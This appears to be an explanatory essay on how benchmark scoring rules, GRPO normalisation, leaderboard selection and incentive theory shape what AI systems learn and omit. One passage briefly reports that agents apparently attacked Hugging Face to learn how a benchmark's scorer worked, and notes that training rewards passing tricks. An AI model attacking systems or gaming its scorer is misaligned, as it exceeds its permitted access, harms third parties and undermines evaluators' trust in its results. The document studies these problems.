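# How benchmark scores shape what AI systems learn, and what they leave unmeasured

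## What a benchmark sees of a system's work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's behaviour on them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. AI companies use them to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the version they release. A score is a single number, but the work behind it may take hundreds of steps, so the score leaves out most of that work. The scoring rule determines which parts are left out.

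Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to a funding problem at DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had paid for much of the early work on AI and had heard many promises about machine translation and object recognition. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework to tell whether anyone was making progress. Under this framework, organisers publish a concrete problem with data for building a solution, then score every entry on data its builders have not seen. MNIST, a well-known later benchmark, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A program names the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

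In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) write that most benchmarking efforts are structured around runtime, accuracy and efficiency (the resources a system uses relative to the quality of its results). They call robustness, ease of use and reproducibility secondary qualities, though they consider these highly important once people deploy a system.

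### From a bug report to a single bit

MNIST needs little more than a folder of images and an answer key. A test has more parts when it is for an agent, a language model that works step by step by running commands and editing files. The tasks are the jobs the agent is given. The harness is the software around the model during the test: the prompts, the tools, the time limits and the environment in which the model acts. A run is one attempt at one task, including every step. After the run, a scorer (a program, an answer key or a judge) applies the benchmark's rule to it. The headline metric, usually an average over all the tasks, is the single number people use to rank and announce systems.

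SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has all of these parts. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the human fix, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, although later audits found faulty tasks there too.

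One of the 500 tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), because the code used a variable before giving it a value. A model that attempts the task gets the text of this report and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It can search the files, reproduce the crash and try out changes. It then submits a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add.

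A script then resets the codebase, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Some are "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it. For kernS, the new test checks that the function returns 2*x/(x-1) for the input that used to crash it. The others are "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed both before and after the human fix and guard against a patch that breaks something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The scorer records a 1, meaning the task is resolved, if the patch applies and every test passes, and a 0 otherwise. The headline metric is the percentage of tasks resolved.

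That single bit covers many outcomes. In an appendix, Jimenez and colleagues sort the patches that apply successfully into six groups. A patch can fix all or part of the issue, and in either case it may or may not break something else. It can also have no effect on any test, or leave the issue unsolved and break code that used to work. Only a full fix that breaks nothing scores 1, so a nearly complete fix gets the same 0 as a patch that made the program worse.

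Patches that score 1 can also differ in ways the score doesn't measure. The tests run only on the patched code, so the score is the same whether the model understood the bug at once or stumbled on a fix after forty attempts. Readability doesn't affect the score either, unless a test happens to depend on it.

### Answer keys, end states and judges

SWE-bench scores what a run leaves behind. Other benchmarks score differently, and the type of scorer largely settles what can count.

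Answer matching is the simplest grading method. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. A program extracts the chosen letter from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. The reasoning before the letter doesn't affect the score, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct derivation.

An end-state check, such as SWE-bench's test suite, tests only the final state of a run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A strength of end-state checks is that an agent can't pass them by writing fluent prose. They also leave the agent free to find its own route, which is sensible when a job has many good solutions. However, nothing about the route affects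 the result unless it changes the part of the end state being checked.

A judge, human or model, reads the work and grades it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a second language model to extract and grade each answer. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and chose a reason, such as a failure of core functionality, damage to other code, or poor code quality. Judges can weigh qualities that unit tests don't cover, and these maintainers found about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests unfit to merge. But human judgments are noisy, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written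 patches that the projects had already merged. Model judges have a similar weakness, since the choice of model can noticeably change the score.

Benchmark designers can combine several scorers in one task, but many agent benchmarks rely on an end-state check. This check is easy to repeat and, when the tests are reliable, gives the same result every time.

### Two ways to merge 200 records

An invented example shows what such a check misses. A company's customer table contains 200 duplicate records, and an agent has to merge them into the originals. When the agent finishes, a program queries the database for active customers and compares the result with a correct list prepared by the test's designers.

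In run A, the agent takes 40 seconds. It deletes the duplicates and reports only that it merged 200 records. In run B, it takes 90 seconds. It exports the table to a file, then marks each duplicate as merged, which removes it from the active list but keeps it in the table. It also logs which record it merged each duplicate into. The active list is correct after both runs, so both pass.

Suppose the rule awards 1 for passing and subtracts 0.001 for every second:

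score = (1 if the check passes, otherwise 0) − 0.001 × seconds

Run A gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Run B gets 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

| Feature of the run | Run A | Run B | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active list matches the correct list | yes | yes | +1 for both |
| Time | 40 s | 90 s | −0.04 for A, −0.09 for B |
| Copy of the table before any change | no | yes | none |
| What happened to the duplicates | deleted | marked, still in the table | none |
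| Log of which record absorbed which | no | yes | none |

The list and the clock are scored properties, meaning features of a run that can change its score. The list did not make A's score differ from B's, but it is still a scored property because a wrong merge would have lowered the score by a full point. The last three rows are unscored properties, which cannot change the score. The order in which the agent worked through the table and the wording of its final message are also unscored.

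Nobody at the company cares whether the agent went through the customers alphabetically, but they may care a great deal about the log. Suppose two of the "duplicates" turn out to be a father and son with the same name and address. After run B, a clerk can look up the merge and restore the missing record, but after run A, the clerk needs a backup from somewhere else, if one exists. A blind spot is an unscored property that matters to the people who will use or be affected by the system, so what counts as one depends on the setting. If the table held only dummy data, outright deletion would do no harm.

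A benchmark can also score something the user never requested. OpenAI describes a task in the original SWE-bench whose test required a warning message to be worded exactly one way, though the person who reported the issue had not asked for a warning.

In the customer example, the exported file, the marked records and the log all still exist when run B ends. An end-state check could have covered them, and this one misses them only because it queries just the active list. It is harder to tell whether the agent made the export before it touched the table, because a scorer would need timestamps or a record of the run to establish the order of steps.

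The other detail is that an export and a log are useful when a merge turns out to be wrong. A run with a wrong merge has already failed the check, and the rule awards no points for being easy to repair. Whether the run passes or fails, the precautions add no points and the time they take reduces the score. Adjusting the time penalty does not help, because the two runs tie when the penalty is zero and A scores higher when it is positive.

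### What a score entitles anyone to conclude

The 0.96 is a correct measurement of something, but describing it as a measurement of something else is misleading. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where IQ scores raise the same problem.

Freiesleben and Zezulka attach validity to the interpretation of a score rather than to the score itself. (A rival account treats it as a property of the measuring instrument.) They write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and further assumptions A together support an inference I. In the customer records example, run A scored 0.96 and run B scored 0.91. Inferring that run A reached the correct list sooner requires hardly any further assumption. Inferring that run A did the better job of merging the records requires assuming that only the final list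 and the time matter, which is false for a company that may have to reverse a mistake. There is therefore little point in asking whether a benchmark is valid until someone has stated the claim it is meant to support. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the claim first, then specifying the conditions under which it would follow, collecting evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports.

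Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examine what this 500-task subset of SWE-bench tests. The developers who screened the tasks had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. From this, Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. They do not extend the claim to designing systems or developing new features.

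Even the narrow claim holds only if the models did not see the answers beforehand, and that condition is easy to break. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company stopped reporting the score because models had been exposed to the problems and solutions during training.

### The harness moves the score too

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model, though people usually attribute it to the model alone. A model cannot open a file or run a test without a harness, and evaluators build their harnesses differently. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes the harness the research institute uses for its own runs, which consists of a fairly simple prompt, a command line, tools for editing files and a cap on the amount of text the model may process. The model has no network access. Epoch AI also removes the part of each project's history that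 contains the human fix, which the model could otherwise look up. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines.

These choices affect the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that operates the agent and supplies its prompts and tools) makes a difference of up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both models date from 2025, but the problem continued into 2026. In February of that year, Epoch AI overhauled its own scaffold, environments and token limits, reran key models and saw performance improve significantly. Computing resources also affect scores. For Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise*, engineers ran one Claude model through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same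 harness under six resource limits, and success rates rose as the limits loosened.

The effect is sometimes small. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products for their own models. The specialised products did no better, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Harness effects seem to be largest for weaker models and under tight limits. According to DAIR.AI's summary of Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the model could keep only about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) in view at once, and a harness that shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one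 is better if their developers used different harnesses.

Runs with similar pass rates can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The pass rate doesn't measure this difference, which matters to anyone paying for the tokens.

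## How a score comes to change a system's behaviour

A score changes a system's behaviour only when somebody uses it to make a decision. Developers use scores to decide which behaviour to reinforce in training and which version of a model to release. Researchers and investors use them to decide what to build and what to fund. Companies also choose which scores to publish, which affects everyone else's decisions. Training directly changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while a funding decision may take years to affect them. AI companies rarely disclose which benchmarks they use to guide training, so most of the evidence comes from published research on small models and from outsiders' studies of public leaderboards.

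### Training on tasks with a checker

A score changes a system's behaviour most directly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) named. A model attempts a task several times, an automatic check such as a unit test or an answer key scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the second model with a function that verifies the answer. Scores rose on targeted benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and the model maintained its performance on other tasks.

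A training task of this kind has the same parts as a benchmark task, and the method used to build SWE-bench would produce training tasks as easily as test tasks. The difference is that training uses the result to update the model's weights.

In published research, the training tasks often closely resemble the test. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on 500 problems held out from the same collection. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained and tested a model on the same 30 problems from the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They withheld the answers and rewarded each attempt for agreeing with the majority of the model's attempts. They acknowledge that the AIME result measures adaptation to that benchmark, not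 performance on unseen problems.

Large AI companies may model their training tasks on particular benchmarks. This is only an inference, but it is plausible because the domains where answers are easy to check automatically also have many benchmarks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, calls this kind of reinforcement learning a leading way to improve models on maths and code. It mainly analyses open-weight models, which anyone can download and study.

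The reward depends on the scorer's result, so training reinforces any behaviour that passes, including tricks. Agents can also direct their effort at the scorer instead of the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how a benchmark's scorer worked.

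### Eight runs through GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage of a run = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The algorithm makes the steps in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A run with an advantage of zero does not change the model. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

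Suppose the agent that had to merge 200 duplicate customer records makes eight attempts. Four are like run A, which deleted the duplicates in 40 seconds, and four are like run B, which took 90 seconds because it also exported the table and kept a log. Under pass/fail scoring, all eight get a reward of 1. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and training on this group doesn't make the agent any more or less likely to keep a copy of the table.

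Now add the penalty of 0.001 per second. A-type runs score 0.96 and B-type runs 0.91, so the mean is 0.935 and the standard deviation is 0.025:

A: (0.96 − 0.935) / 0.025 = +1

B: (0.91 − 0.935) / 0.025 = −1

Speed counts for little in the scoring rule, 0.05 here against a full point for a correct list, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale. If the penalty per second is c, the two scores are 1 − 40c and 1 − 90c, the mean is 1 − 65c and the standard deviation is 25c. The advantages are then 25c/25c and −25c/25c, so c cancels and they would still be +1 and −1 if the penalty were a hundred times smaller.

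The penalty depends only on time, but the algorithm adjusts the probability of everything the agent did in a run. Deleting the duplicates without making a copy becomes more likely, and the export and the log become less likely. The agent therefore learns to work in ways that are harder to undo.

Gwak and Ritter derive the same cancellation for their own method. An attempt earns +1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 for disagreeing, plus or minus an adjustment of at most 0.05 that depends on the model's confidence or on how its uncertainty varied during the answer. When every attempt in a group agrees, only the adjustment differs between them, and its weight approximately cancels. They use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs and would give about ±0.94 in the customer example. A "full-size push" refers to the size of the advantage, which, as they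 point out, does not fix the size of the change to the model's weights. That depends on the gradients and on limits built into the algorithm.

### What failed runs do to the calculation

The picture is different when some of the runs fail. Suppose a failed run takes 65 seconds and so scores −0.065. The advantages for different groups of eight are then:

| Group | A-type run | B-type run | Failed run | Gap between A and B |
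| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 A, 4 B | +1.00 | −1.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 3 A, 3 B, 2 failed | +0.63 | +0.52 | −1.73 | 0.12 |
| 2 A, 2 B, 4 failed | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 | 0.10 |

With two failures in the group, B-type runs also get a positive advantage, and the gap between A and B shrinks to about one seventeenth of what it was. The size of the penalty matters again, so making it ten times smaller would make the gap about ten times smaller. This happens because the failures now supply most of the spread in the rewards. *TRiMS* (2026) gives the standard deviation for pure pass/fail rewards when k of G runs pass as √(k(G − k))/G. That is 0.43 when six of eight pass and 0.5 when four do, far larger than the 0.025 that came from the time penalty alone.

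The better the agent already is, the more often all eight runs pass. If runs succeed independently, an agent with a 50% pass rate passes all eight about 0.4% of the time, compared with 43% at a 90% pass rate and 92% at 99%. A small time penalty therefore has the most influence on tasks the agent has already mastered, where it affects which of several ways of succeeding the agent learns to use.

When every run in a group fails, the runs' scores again differ only because of the time taken, so the quickest failures get a positive advantage and an agent that cannot do the job learns to fail sooner. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a related breakdown in language-model agents that received a small extra reward for prediction at each step. In all-fail groups, this reward could dominate the advantage even though it added little to the total score. The agents collapsed into behaviour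 that was optimal for prediction. Comparison agents trained with the same penalty for invalid actions and the same normalisation never collapsed in this way.

Dividing by the standard deviation can be useful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it works as an adaptive step size. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the division helps when rewards are reliable, has little effect when they are sparse and free of noise, and does harm when they are noisy and close together. Relatedly, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the training signal for a task is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. The time penalty in the customer example is a borderline case because the clock is accurate, but a difference of a few seconds may reflect a slow server more than anything the agent did.

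Some developers remove the division. Kassenaar and colleagues did so because they wanted to reward short answers and found that, as in the example, normalisation turned tiny differences in length within all-correct groups into full-size advantages. Without the division, A-type runs get +0.025 and B-type runs get −0.025, so the preference stays as small as the rule made it. *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead of the group's.

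The extra signal can also be useful. Gwak and Ritter kept the division, and one version of their adjustment raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points compared with the same training without it. When the runs in a group are equally correct, what the model learns depends on the extra term that separates them. In the customer example, a small bonus for keeping a copy would reverse the signs if it outweighed the penalty for the extra 50 seconds.

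### Choosing which version to release

Near the end of a project, a developer typically has several candidate models that differ in their training data or settings. Picking one by its score does not change any candidate's weights, but it determines which behaviour reaches the public. Selection is blunter than training because the developer can only choose among existing differences. But the choice can favour any of those differences, including ones nobody intended.

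The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers tested several unreleased variants at once and could publish only the score of the variant they chose. Among the private variants tested between January and March 2025, they identified 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

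Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the candidates are equally good, because each score contains some luck. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. The gain in rating points depends on how widely the scores spread. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as fresh votes arrive.

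Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is within the expected noise, but noise can still give a provider a higher rank. Two different versions of a larger model then received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and even these margins of error overlap.

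LMArena also disputes that the testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It says its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had a stake. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

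Where the points came from matters more for a model's behaviour than the argument about them. If the winning variant was merely lucky, selecting it distorts the ranking, but users get much the same model they would have had anyway. LMArena holds that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. If LMArena is right, private testing changes what users receive by moving models towards whatever Arena visitors vote for.

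### Tuning the data and the harness

Benchmark results can also guide the choice of training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much such data might help, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with identical settings, on training mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users.

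The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, without human votes, and that the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself.

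The experiment shows that training on a benchmark's kind of prompt can raise scores on similar prompts without raising general knowledge, but it doesn't show that any company trained on its Arena data. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies did, given how much a high rank is worth. They add that a company could also use the data indirectly, by using its mix of topics to decide how much weight to give other training data or by writing synthetic examples in the same style.

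Developers can also choose the harness that produces the best result. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, whose developers raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points. Customers get the tuned behaviour if the company ships the same harness, but if it ships the model alone, the tuning has changed only the score.

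### What a laboratory gains by following the score

These choices all cost money, so a company has to decide which improvements are worth paying for. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model the decision as a game between two players. A benchmark designer publishes a score that weights each test item. A laboratory then decides how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), fine-tuning on example answers, or reinforcement learning. The laboratory wants a high score, but effort is costly and it dislikes the risk that an expensive training run will disappoint.

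If A describes how much each activity improves each item, C describes what effort costs, and v holds the weights, the laboratory's best choice of effort is:

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

The laboratory puts more effort into activities that improve heavily weighted items and require few resources. The formula does not include each item's value to society, which Haupt and colleagues write as w. That value influences the laboratory only if the designer has built it into the weights.

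The expected improvement on the items is Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ describes how easily effort raises them, separately and together. Suppose a benchmark has an item for a correct customer list with weight 1 and an item for recoverable changes with weight 0. The laboratory puts no effort into recoverability for its own sake, so the expected change in recoverability is the entry of M that links the two items. This entry is positive if the work on correct lists also makes changes more recoverable, negative if it makes them less recoverable, and zero if it does neither.

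Haupt and colleagues also work out which weights would serve society best. For a single item, the answer is:

v* = xw / (x + rs)

Here x is how easily effort improves the item, s is the noise in its measurement and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If w = 1 and x = 4, the best weight is 0.8 when rs = 1 and 0.5 when rs = 4. A valuable quality can therefore deserve a reduced weight because its measurement is noisy. This gives designers a defensible reason to favour a low-noise test of the end state over a noisy judgement of how the agent reached it, but it does not justify a weight of zero for something valuable that effort can improve.

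Haupt and colleagues applied the model to OLMES, a collection of standard language-model tests. They based the value of each item on a survey asking 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or assist with, and estimated the cost of improvement from a family of 4-billion-parameter models with different amounts of training. Few items called on the activities that workers most wanted AI to improve. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to raise scores on about half of the items, reinforcement learning on about a third, and pretraining on 14%. Laboratories trying to raise an ordinary average would therefore tend to focus on items that respond to fine-tuning.

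This result about score-seeking laboratories is derived from theory rather than observed in practice. Real companies also care about customers, reputation and safety, and Haupt and colleagues note that workers' preferences are only one part of social welfare. The formula is most useful for showing that leaving something out of the score removes a reason to spend money on it.

### Research agendas and money

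Scores can influence which AI systems get built. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks affect who can take part in AI research and what they choose to study. Work that raises a familiar score by a point or two is easy to publish and compare. A new approach has to compete with methods that have been tuned for years on the same tests, and a team often needs a great deal of computing power to produce comparable results.

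Their evidence is mostly historical. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers shifted their attention to support vector machines. Early neural approaches to machine translation also date from the 1990s, but statistical systems dominated until neural ones became competitive in the 2010s. Neural networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI.

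It is hard to say how much of the delay the benchmarks caused. Neural networks also needed faster chips and more data, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, and benchmarks eventually showed that neural translation was better. Another of their examples fits their argument less well, because it suggests that a weak benchmark result did not always keep a method from succeeding. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, did not claim better samples than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

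There is less evidence that scores affect investment. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that billions of dollars of investment are now being judged by Arena scores. This is a commentator's assessment, and it does not establish how much any investor paid for a higher rank. Investors also see revenue and user numbers, so the effect of a leaderboard is hard to isolate. Omitting a property such as reversibility from benchmarks probably means fewer people work on it, but this is hard to confirm because nobody can observe projects that never started.

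### Deciding which results to publish

Selective reporting of benchmark scores indirectly affects how AI systems behave, when other people later use the published scores to choose a model or a research direction. It does not change the model that was scored. If a company reports only the best results for a version it was going to release anyway, users get the same system with a more flattering description.

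On Chatbot Arena, a provider could test many variants, release one and leave the other results unpublished. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. They recommend publishing every result permanently and limiting the number of variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. LMArena made a smaller concession. It said that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected another 2,000 votes.

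Launch announcements allow a less obvious kind of selection. Marie compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models within about a week of one another in 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies' headline scores ranged from 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores did not come from a single experiment, although they look like a ranking. Google and Meta said they had taken competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and several figures in OpenAI's tables exactly match ones Anthropic had published earlier.

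Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published result if the source is clear and the test conditions match. He worries that a company can tune the set-up for its own new model and then compare the result with older or less favourable ones for its rivals. On AutomationBench, for example, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Deliberate understatement cannot explain this gap, because the competitor's figure was higher. Marie attributes such differences to some mixture of benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets and scoring. A buyer or researcher who sees only one of the two tables cannot tell from it that the other company reported a different score.

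## What optimisation does to the properties a score omits

When a developer raises a score, an unscored property can improve, stay the same or get worse. The outcome depends largely on whether the property competes with the score for something scarce, such as time or effort. Management scholars and economists studied this problem in human workplaces before AI researchers did.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

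*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) collects cases in which an organisation hoped for one behaviour and rewarded another. Society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. At one American insurance company, new claims staff soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company judged their accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, and policyholders complained about underpayments but not overpayments. It also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, and writing to a doctor for clarification slowed payment.

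Kerr offers several explanations. Managers like simple, countable standards, and some parts of a job are easier to see than others. Sometimes the people in charge don't want the behaviour they claim to want, or they care more about fairness than efficiency. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the organisations he criticised, arguing that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once. Kerr accepts that some people do unrewarded work well, but calls the employer in such cases only "a fortunate bystander".

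Campbell's law and Goodhart's law make similar observations. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a numerical indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it should monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) attributes that sentence to Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropological article about audit in British universities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern formulation to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

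None of these maxims specifies when a measure will fail or how much harm will follow. A model with explicit assumptions is more useful for that.

### When two tasks compete for effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a principal who wants work done and an agent who divides effort among several tasks. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills on the test.

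In the model, a bonus for test scores draws a teacher's effort away from thinking skills if the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that work on basic skills makes work on thinking skills harder. If the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier, the bonus increases effort on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best size for the bonus when the principal can measure only one of the tasks. Their formula becomes simpler if the marginal cost of each task rises by 1 for every unit of effort on that task and by k for every unit of effort on the other:

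α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rs(1 − k²))

Here α is the bonus per unit of measured performance, B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, r is the agent's risk aversion, and s is the noise in the measurement. If B₁, B₂ and rs all equal 1, the best bonus is 0.50 for independent tasks (k = 0), 0.29 for substitutes with k = 0.5, and 0.86 for complements with k = −0.5. For independent tasks, the formula is the same as the one Haupt and colleagues found for the weight of a single benchmark item. The k terms add the effect on unmeasured work. If the tasks are substitutes and the unmeasured one is valuable enough, the best bonus can be zero or negative.

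In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home-building example, the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous or attentive to detail, and a job done with no attention to these qualities is worthless. The builder can move attention freely between them and punctuality. Any bonus for finishing on time makes a minute spent on punctuality pay more than a minute spent on detail, so the builder stops attending to detail altogether. With a fixed wage, the builder gains nothing by favouring either and will follow the homeowner's wishes, up to the amount of work that people do willingly without a bonus. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Where the tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

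Their case for weak incentives relies on an agent that does useful work without them. Pretraining gives language models something similar. A model may comment its code because the code it learned from had comments, even if no scorer reads them. A developer can weaken the incentive by stopping training early or by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Shrinking a penalty is less reliable, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can cancel the penalty's size when every run passes.

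The conflict of interest also has a different origin in AI. A teacher has aims of her own, whereas *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an AI agent's "values" as objective functions that people program. On that view, the conflict arises because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete too, and that people rely on a supporting structure outside the contract to interpret them. For example, a builder knows not to leave the front door open overnight, even though no clause forbids it. An AI agent follows such unwritten terms only if it has learned to during training.

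### An example with a fixed budget

A small calculation shows how a property that a benchmark omits can be unharmed at first and then suffer. Let x be the effort an agent puts into what the benchmark scores, and y the effort it puts into something useful that the benchmark leaves out, such as keeping records. The score is x, but the true value of the work is 2√x + 2√y, so both kinds of effort matter and have diminishing returns. The agent has a limited budget of effort, so x + y cannot exceed 1.

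| x (the score) | y (unscored) | Budget used | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.19 |
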